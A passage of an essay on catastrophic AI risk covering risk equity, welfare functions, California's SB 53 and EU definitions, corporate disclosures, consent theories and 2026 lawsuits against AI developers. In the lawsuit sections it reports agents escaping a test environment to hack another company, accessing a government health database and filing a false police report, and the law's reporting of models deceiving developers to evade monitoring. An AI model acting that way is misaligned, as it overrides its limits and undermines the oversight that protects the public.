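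Both measures treat individuals as interchangeable, so they cannot capture the loss of a whole people when the attacker destroys one nation. Gajdos and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is inappropriate when differences between groups matter.

Nobody knows how closely AI failures would be correlated. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, when the correlation is unknown, spreading risk more equally makes the total loss more uncertain. If one person faces a 1/2 risk of death and another a 1/4 risk, the chance that both die could be anything from 0 to 1/4. If each faces a 3/8 risk, it could be anything from 0 to 3/8. If we know only that everyone in the world has a 1% risk, we could be facing a predictable 82 million deaths or a 1% chance that everyone dies. Evidence about whether AI systems share flaws is therefore as important as evidence about how often each system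 fails.

### Which preference people hold

Since the two preferences can conflict, several researchers have asked people to choose between them. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) reports an early survey that described a group of 100 people. Either one of them, not yet identified, would certainly die, or each would face an independent 1-in-100 risk of death. With the independent risks, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. Of the 118 participants, 100 chose the single certain death, which suggests catastrophe aversion.

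Later studies mostly found the opposite. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reports that when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question in 1988, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. The paper lists 19 results from studies of this kind. Thirteen point towards accepting catastrophes, three point towards avoiding them, and three are mixed.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks from the count. In another of Keller and Sarin's questions, a health officer has too little serum to protect 100 islanders from a fatal disease. Giving everyone the same dose leaves each with a 10% risk, while giving it all to the 50 northerners leaves them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Ten deaths are expected either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which Rheinberger and Treich count as accepting catastrophe because equal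 risks make the death toll slightly more variable. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. The researchers also asked which option was fairer, and the answers almost perfectly matched people's choices. The result is good evidence of a preference for equal risks, but very weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophe.

A survey about the London Underground separates the two better. Of 222 people, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20% thought the single accident was worse.

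Wording can reverse which option most people choose. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. In a later version that mentioned both lives saved and deaths, 43% chose the certain option.

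The type of danger may matter too. One study found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear accidents, while another found the reverse for road accidents. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people react more strongly to rare dangers they dread and cannot control. AI may resemble nuclear power in this respect, but none of these studies covered AI. Most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are a poor guide to what people think about losing billions.

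More recent research supports the importance of equality. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 73% of participants were more averse to inequality across society than to risk in their own lives. That figure excludes gambles involving death, and some participants refused any gamble with other people's lives, whatever the possible gain.

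People may also care less about a risk because others share it. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2026) gave 91 participants, mostly students in Rome, €20 each and a 5% chance of losing it. In one condition, each person had a separate random draw, as in B. In the other, a single draw applied to everyone, as in A. Participants offered an average of €2.21 to remove the separate risk but only €1.92 to remove the shared one, although their own chance of losing was the same. Losing €20 is very different from dying, so the experiment shows only that sharing a risk can make it seem less serious. If the same is true of AI, people may be less willing to pay to prevent A than B, even though only A could end humanity.

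### How welfare functions rank the scenarios

Economists often compare policies with a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns everyone's well-being into a single score. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) examines how several such functions treat risk equity and catastrophes. A utilitarian function adds up well-being. A prioritarian function gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, and its results depend on whether it applies that weight to each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die or to what actually happens to each person.

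To apply these functions to A, B and C, suppose that a living person has a well-being of 1 and a dead person 0. Taking the square root of well-being is a simple way to give extra weight to the worse off. The table gives the average score per person, and higher scores are better:

| Welfare function | A | B | C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | All equal |
| Prioritarian about prospects | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.990 | C |
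| Prioritarian about what actually happens | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | All equal |
| Utilitarian, with extra weight on very bad outcomes for society | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.995 | A |

The utilitarian function depends only on the expected number of deaths, so it gives no weight to risk equity or catastrophes. Prioritarianism about prospects favours risk equity, since the people in C have no chance of survival, but it ranks A and B equally. Prioritarianism about what actually happens ranks all three scenarios equally, because everyone who dies ends up equally badly off and the expected number of deaths is always 82 million.

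The function in the last row takes the square root of society's average well-being in each possible outcome, then averages across outcomes. This makes it catastrophe-averse. Keeney's conflict reappears here because, when risks are independent, making them more equal lowers the function's value.

Changing the weighting in the opposite direction makes A the best of the three. The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed scoring each outcome by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. With the square-root weighting, A scores 0.990, while B and C score about 0.980. A scores higher because either everyone lives or everyone dies, so nobody ends up worse off than anyone else, whereas in B and C the survivors are much better off than the dead. This ranking follows from caring about equality in how people's lives turn out and giving no weight to future generations, though many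 people will find it hard to accept that a 1% chance of extinction is better than a certain loss of 1% of the population.

Adler and colleagues show that cost-benefit analysis based on the value of a statistical life favours risk equity among equally wealthy people. Someone in great danger will usually pay more for the same reduction in risk, because money is less useful to a person who will probably die anyway. But the method is not catastrophe-averse. A government that relied on it would have no reason to spend more on preventing A than on preventing B, unless it separately valued humanity's survival.

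### Why catastrophe aversion is disputed

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends giving extra weight to very large disasters. Rheinberger and Treich describe his example of three environmental problems: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50% chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. Each has about 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would do more than a million times as much damage as losing 200 people. Survivors would lose most of the doctors, farmers and officials they depended on. But if that caused more deaths, a full count of expected deaths should already include them. Catastrophe aversion in the strict sense requires a reason to give mass deaths extra weight even after counting all their consequences.

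One objection is that such extra weight can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can replace A with a version of B in which each person's independent risk is 1.1%. A catastrophe-averse planner could approve the change, and one using the function in the last row of the table would. Yet everyone's own risk of death would rise, and expected deaths would rise by 8.2 million. Economists regard it as a serious flaw if a rule can favour a policy that worsens everyone's prospects. A defender can reply that people care about more than their own survival, and may willingly accept an extra 0.1% risk to make sure that humanity doesn't end.

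Another objection is that dying together can be better than dying separately. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect. Each person has a 1-in-4 risk however they split up, but if they fly together, none of them will have to mourn the others. The US president and vice-president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Gajdos and colleagues describe a similar choice on a sinking ship with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The captain can draw lots for the two places, or let everyone board and accept a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks. Each passenger has a 50% chance of survival either way. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes should draw lots, while someone who values a shared fate should let everyone board.

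The two kinds of reason conflict in the case of human extinction. In terms of bereavement, A is better than B, because A leaves nobody to grieve, while the 82 million deaths in B would leave hundreds of millions of people in mourning. But A also leaves nobody to carry on anything the dead cared about, and in that respect humanity is more like the presidency than the family.

People may fear A more than B because they count future lives or value humanity's survival for its own sake, not because they are catastrophe-averse. A fifth scenario can test this. It has a 2% chance of killing half the world's population, chosen at random. Expected deaths are also 82 million, but humanity would probably survive. A catastrophe-averse person would consider this scenario far worse than B, because 4.1 billion people might die at once. Someone who fears A only because it could end humanity would have no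 reason to consider it much worse than B, unless losing half the population would make permanent collapse likely.

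## Whom current laws and company policies protect

Lawmakers who regulate catastrophic risk have to define a catastrophe in terms that a company can follow and a court can apply. Their definition determines whose losses count. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition, which covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage. The European Union's definition also covers harm to people's rights and to society as a whole.

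### California's definition, clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

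- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition doesn't require the 50 people to live in California, so an attack that killed 60 people in Kenya would count. Human extinction would also count if it resulted from one of the listed acts, but it falls into the same category as 51 serious injuries. Developers may set thresholds at several levels, but they don't have to treat the death of everyone as worse than the death of 51 people. The law gives no separate weight to the generations who would never be born, so it protects them only if precautions against smaller disasters also prevent extinction.

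Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million for each person killed or badly hurt, less than twice the $11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation used for a single death in 2021. The property limit gives less protection to people who own little. An AI-driven attack would pass it by burning down just over 1,000 homes worth $1 million each, but would have to destroy more than 100,000 homes worth $10,000 each.

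Under SB 53, property can be intangible, so stolen trade secrets might count as a property loss, but a fall in share prices does not. Investors who lost billions because an AI company's model caused a scandal would not be victims of a catastrophe under the law.

The words "single incident" in SB 53 exclude many harms that add up slowly. Suppose a model that has escaped its developer's control causes 300 accidents over two years, each killing ten people. Together they kill 3,000 people, but none comes near the threshold of 50. A court might treat the series as one incident, since the law doesn't define "incident", but it could hardly do the same for the many unrelated disruptions in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario.

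The clause about human oversight matters most for cyberattacks. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step while breaking into a hospital's computers, the attack has human supervision. On a plain reading, it therefore falls outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients die, unless the model also evades someone's control.

SB 53 also excludes three sources of risk: information that the public can already get in much the same form elsewhere, harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, and lawful activity of the federal government. Under the law, a lawful federal military or surveillance operation is not a catastrophic risk, however many people it harms. SB 53 may therefore not help people whose own government targets them.

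The duty to report incidents is broader. A developer must tell the state about a loss of control that injures even one person. It must also report when a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027.

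Legislators weakened the bill in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made developers' assessments of their internally used models confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

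The law's computing threshold leaves out people harmed by less powerful models, and its revenue threshold means that most of the duties do not protect people harmed by smaller companies' models. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that both kinds of model may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### New York and Illinois

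Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt the same basic template. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word, including the single incident and all the exclusions. They therefore count the same losses and differ mainly in how the state checks on developers:

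| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed; first duties start January 1, 2027, frameworks and audits a year later |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
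| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York legislators originally passed an audit requirement too. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Auditors don't have to judge whether the framework protects the right people or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

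New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but victims anywhere in the world count towards the threshold of 50. Both the RAISE Act and the Illinois law rule out private lawsuits for violations, though victims keep whatever rights they have under other laws.

All three state laws could lose force if Congress overrides them. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reported in June that Congress was beginning to debate a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, while the Trump administration was trying to curb state AI laws through an executive order. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

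### The European definition

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines *systemic risk* as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. The impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

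This definition covers losses that the American ones omit. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the European Union's Act, gives examples that include harm to democratic processes, disruption of critical sectors, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. Harm to public institutions can therefore count as a systemic risk even if nobody dies. Harm can also build up over many separate incidents. The European rules also cover models trained with less computing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the European threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one.

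People outside Europe have weaker protection, because a danger that affected only them might not have a significant impact on the EU market and so might not count as a systemic risk. A developer that made its model refuse to help with biological weapons would probably protect people everywhere, but one that tested for political manipulation only in European languages would not.

The Act leaves the practical details to a code of practice, published in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code, in their *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the chapter must always assess four dangers:

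- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They start from a list of risk types, including risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being, and then write scenarios of how each risk they identify could come about (ALLAI, 2025). They must keep reducing the risks until these are acceptable, but they judge for themselves what is acceptable. The broad definition therefore protects firmly against the four named dangers, but protection against others, such as large-scale discrimination, depends on how hard a developer looks for them.

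The reporting rules also treat damage to services as serious in itself. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer must report within two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model permanently disabled a power grid would have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

The invented cases below show the differences. Each takes place in Europe and involves a model that both sets of rules cover. The answers follow from the rules' wording, some of which a court could read differently.

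| Case | Catastrophic risk in the three states? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| A gang directs a model in a cyberattack on hospitals, and 80 patients die | Probably not, because people supervise the attack | Yes |
| An escaped model causes 300 accidents that kill ten people each | Only if they count as one incident | Yes |
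| AI-written propaganda ruins an election, but nobody is hurt | No | Yes |
| For ten years, a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group | No | Possibly, if the developer identifies the risk |
| Over 30 years, ministries hand all their decisions to AI systems | No | Unclear, because they do so willingly |

The American definitions do not cover the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The EU AI Act's phrase "society as a whole" might include it, but the Act regulates models, and no single model would be responsible. None of these definitions mentions future people, who would bear most of the loss.

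### Thresholds that companies set

The state laws leave much of the detail to the developers. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that doesn't follow its framework violates the law, so commitments that were once voluntary become enforceable. The developer can still weaken those commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

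Some companies' policies have described much larger disasters than the state laws do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not reach OpenAI's figure for deaths. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Both companies' figures are far below the million deaths in the Delphi study's definition.

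Companies also decide which dangers to track, including those that could affect elections. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in its framework and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

State definitions may now be leading companies to adopt lower numbers in their own policies. Crowell & Moring think the industry may be starting to conform to the three states' requirements, and cite a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework designed to match them. If so, other features of the state definition could also become standard, such as the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

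### What the largest companies acknowledge

Most companies that use AI are not frontier developers and have no such framework. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined disclosures by the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages about the 24 risks in their earlier Delphi study. Human reviewers then checked every classification. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

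Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. The researchers estimate that the same is true of 62% of the largest 1,000. Discrimination was the most widely acknowledged risk, at 41% of the top 100. The table compares acknowledgement with the Delphi panel's judgements for the five risks it considered most severe:

| Risk | Experts' probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it |
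|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

None of the other 100 companies in the sample acknowledged the concentration of power either. Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Companies were also no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts held them most responsible for. Eleven of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values.

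Companies in the top 100 were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it, by about 7 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale. But companies in sectors rated extremely vulnerable to a risk still failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

One explanation is that companies report dangers to their own finances and neglect those that would harm markets, institutions or the public. An annual report is mainly for investors, who may do very well if power and wealth become concentrated in the companies they own. Discrimination mostly hurts people outside the company, but it can also lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, which may be why so many companies mention it.

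The study can't show that companies ignore the risks they leave out. A company may manage a danger without writing about it, and 71 of the top 100 reported some kind of precaution, though they rarely linked it to a particular risk. The sample also excludes unlisted companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The finding about concentrated power is therefore evidence about large companies' public statements in early 2026, and offers little evidence about the two developers whose models might concentrate power the most.

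### The case for narrow thresholds

A narrow definition is easier to apply. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it helps people make a pathogen or breaks into a protected computer system, but nobody has a comparable test for whether it will weaken democracy over the next twenty years. After an incident, investigators can count the dead and estimate the damage, while honest regulators could disagree about whether society as a whole had suffered. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the narrower American approach may prove more sustainable.

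It also expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. People in states and countries without such a law would then benefit from it, although their own governments could not enforce it.

A law on catastrophes does not have to protect everyone from every harm. The law firm Fisher Phillips observes that most other state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, so the people whom SB 53 leaves out may have other protection, although it is sometimes slow to arrive. The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, but Saeri and colleagues note that it has deferred them until December 2027 or later. It is harder to identify another law that would protect future generations or guard against the gradual loss of self-government.

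SB 53's numerical threshold of 50 would also not settle a case on its own. Because the law concerns risks that may never come about, a court would first have to decide whether a risk was "foreseeable and material" and whether human oversight was "meaningful". These terms leave about as much room for argument as the European ones.

The state laws are enforceable mostly because they require paperwork. An attorney general can easily establish that a company published no framework or missed a reporting deadline. That would still be true if legislators also required companies to publish what they knew about their models' effects on elections or on particular groups. The added requirement would mean more work for developers and, probably, some vague reports that nobody could verify.

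Disclosure can change behaviour even when the law sets no limit on the harm. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after Britain required them to report those emissions. The risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than emissions, so disclosure may have a smaller effect on AI companies.

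*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a first step. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report mentions that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases, and it recommends that California make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

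This is a good argument for passing a narrow law first, but it makes the choice of definition more important, because developers will mostly collect the evidence the definition calls for. Legislators could learn a great deal from five years of reports under SB 53 about models that escape control or help with weapons, but they would learn very little about whether AI had made courts, elections and ministries less answerable to the public.

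## Consent, lawsuits and insurance

Incident reports can help people understand a risk, but they don't give anyone the right to refuse it. A patient can turn down an operation and a worker can leave a dangerous job, but nobody can move out of range of an AI system that might kill everyone. People who never chose the risk can still demand a say in it, sue the developers or claim compensation. All three options become less effective as the number of people at risk grows.

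### Consent and its substitutes

Under the simplest rule, nobody may endanger other people without their permission. One refusal among eight billion people would then be enough to stop AI development, and also driving and air travel, which expose strangers to small risks every day. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he pointed out that anyone who forbids harming people without their consent must also decide how small a chance of harm to forbid.

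If one healthy 25-year-old vetoed a system that would have cured cancer, patients would die as a result. Many philosophers think it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them, which favours the person with the veto, but few think the patients don't count at all.

An elected government can accept some risks on its citizens' behalf, but it has no authority to accept them for anyone else. A vote in the US Congress would give Kenyans no say, so Cremer and Kemp's objection to a small group deciding everyone's fate would still apply.

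Theorists have therefore looked for substitutes for actual consent. To compare them, suppose everyone would live another 40 years without a certain AI system. The system has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, half the world's people gain 20 years of life and the other half gain nothing. On average, people in the first half gain 17 years (95% of 60, minus 40), and people in the other half lose two (95% of 40, minus 40).

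*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to if they were rational and well informed. Doctors rely on it when an unconscious patient needs surgery, and Bostrom's comparison of AI to a bypass operation appeals to a similar idea. But unlike an unconscious patient, most of the people at risk from AI could be asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. I may have been willing to sell you my car last week if you had asked, but that doesn't oblige me to sell it to you today.

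An agreement that never happened can still show good reasons for agreeing, but those reasons differ from person to person. In Bostrom's model, people with few years left to live would want superintelligence sooner than people with many years left would. Imagining that people choose without knowing who they are is one way to remove such differences. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would then choose whatever is best on average, so they would accept the invented gamble, which has an average gain of 7.5 years. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off group. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but applying his reasoning here would mean refusing the gamble, because half the world would be worse off by two years.

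In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less passes this test, since you and I endanger each other with our cars and both get to work. The invented gamble fails it for the half who gain nothing.

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that everyone can share the abundance of the future (Athrappully 2026). To satisfy Hansson, developers or governments would have to make sure that people actually received their share. They could pay cash, but at Jones's figure of $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, paying 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Developers would also owe people in other countries. The usual method of valuing lives would give poor people less,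 because they can afford to pay less for safety, so it would repeat the unfairness the payment was meant to correct.

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Finneron-Burns applied to extinction, imposing a risk is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it, and judging that means comparing individual complaints. The result depends heavily on when people complain. Before the invented gamble, a person in the excluded half can complain about losing two years on average, but if that complaint blocked the gamble, a person in the lucky half could complain about missing out on 17. The excluded half therefore can't reasonably reject the gamble if the only alternative is no gamble, but they can if developers could have shared the medicine more widely and chose not to.

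The complaints are much stronger if we judge them by what actually happens. A victim of the 5% chance loses 40 years, twice what anyone could have gained, which seems to rule the gamble out. But this version of the theory also seems to rule out air travel, since someone killed on the ground by a falling aircraft loses far more than any passenger gains from a flight. Most people want a theory that permits flying, so they have to give some weight to probability. A small enough risk of extinction could then be permissible too, if the benefits were large and widely shared.

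### The suit to stop more capable models

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits sought something close to a refusal on everyone's behalf.

They want two orders, which EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes most clearly. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing, but would leave existing models on the market. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

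The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
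- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to contain

They argue that these practices violate California's policies on safe frontier AI development, public nuisances and unauthorised computer access. Athrappully adds that they cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously.

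Much of the evidence comes from recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that there were hundreds of agents and that OpenAI discovered the attack only days later. It also alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

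The groups also quote the companies' leaders. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's CEO, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. These remarks are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but weaker evidence of its size, because they are guesses.

A judge who wanted to grant the first order would have to decide what "more capable" means for a system that is better at mathematics and worse at writing. The order would also bind only these five developers, so companies elsewhere could continue.

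OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that asks developers to commission outside safety checks, though EconoTimes notes that it sets no mandatory timeline or sanction. Slowing down also carries legal risks, because a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the nonprofits' case, and no defendant had filed a response.

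### An injury that everyone shares

A plaintiff in an American court must have *standing*, the right to sue over a danger, before the court will consider whether the danger is real. In federal court, under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), plaintiffs must show a concrete injury that affects them in particular and has happened or is imminent. They must also show that the defendant caused it and that a court order would probably help. Federal courts turn away *generalized grievances*, complaints that a plaintiff shares equally with every other citizen, such as a wish that the government would obey the law.

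It would be strange to treat one's own death as a generalized grievance just because everyone else would die too. The Supreme Court warned in *United States v. SCRAP* (1973) that if widely shared injuries didn't count, nobody could challenge the most harmful government actions. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), it confirmed that a concrete harm can be enough for standing to sue even if many people share it.

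The need to show that harm is imminent may be a bigger obstacle than the number of victims. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that speculative fear of future harm did not give the remaining plaintiff standing. It added that an American ruling would have no effect on the European laboratory that ran the machine. People suing AI developers can point to actual escapes and to the companies' own warnings, and American courts have jurisdiction over the main defendants. But a federal judge could still ask how an order against five companies would prevent a catastrophe that a sixth might cause.

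Some plaintiffs try to tie the danger to a local injury. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff describes an earlier federal suit that sought, among other things, to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources. The plaintiff says the suit's implications extended far beyond Hawaii.

The federal rule does not bind California's own courts, which may be one reason the nonprofits went there. But since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff can use California's Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property because of the unfair practice, so a 5% chance of being killed is not enough.

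The nonprofits therefore have to show a financial loss. They claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent more than 200 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy. To count, the work must serve a mission the organisation already had and can't be preparation for the lawsuit.

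California's public nuisance law creates a similar difficulty. A public nuisance harms a whole community or a large number of people. A private person can normally sue over one only if they suffered a special injury that the rest of the public did not, so fewer people can sue when the harm is spread more evenly.

A company that an AI agent has hacked would have no such trouble, because it has itself suffered actual losses. But it would have less reason to ask for a freeze on AI development. Hugging Face, for example, could sue OpenAI for the cost of repairing its servers and accept a settlement that helped nobody else.

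### What attorneys general can do

A state attorney general represents the public, and so does not need to have lost money or suffered a special injury. Nuisance law suits this role well, since the harm is supposed to be one that many people share. By mid-November 2026, ten states had sued OpenAI:

| State | Date in 2026 | Main claims | Order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | No new models without outside oversight |
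| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14 | OpenAI misled users and endangered residents' health | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| California | November 16 | OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards | Changed practices and surrender of the profits from them |

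Florida's suit began as a consumer case. *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, in the Hindustan Times, describes accusations that ChatGPT gave information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. Florida made its request about new models in September. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wanted to keep minors off ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General named Altman personally as a defendant, alleging that he directed the product's design and safety policies. If that claim succeeded, a chief executive could face consequences that the company's assets would not cover.

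The court had not ruled on Florida's request by November 12. But after Florida made the request, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing suggests that a lawsuit can change a developer's behaviour long before a verdict, though the Hugging Face attack had already given OpenAI another reason to pause.

Each of the eight states sued in its own state court, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) describes the group as bipartisan and reports that the states also want damages and financial penalties. Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT users, such as those whose delusions it reinforced. The demand about self-improving models goes much further, and a judge might doubt that a case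 about misleading consumers justifies it.

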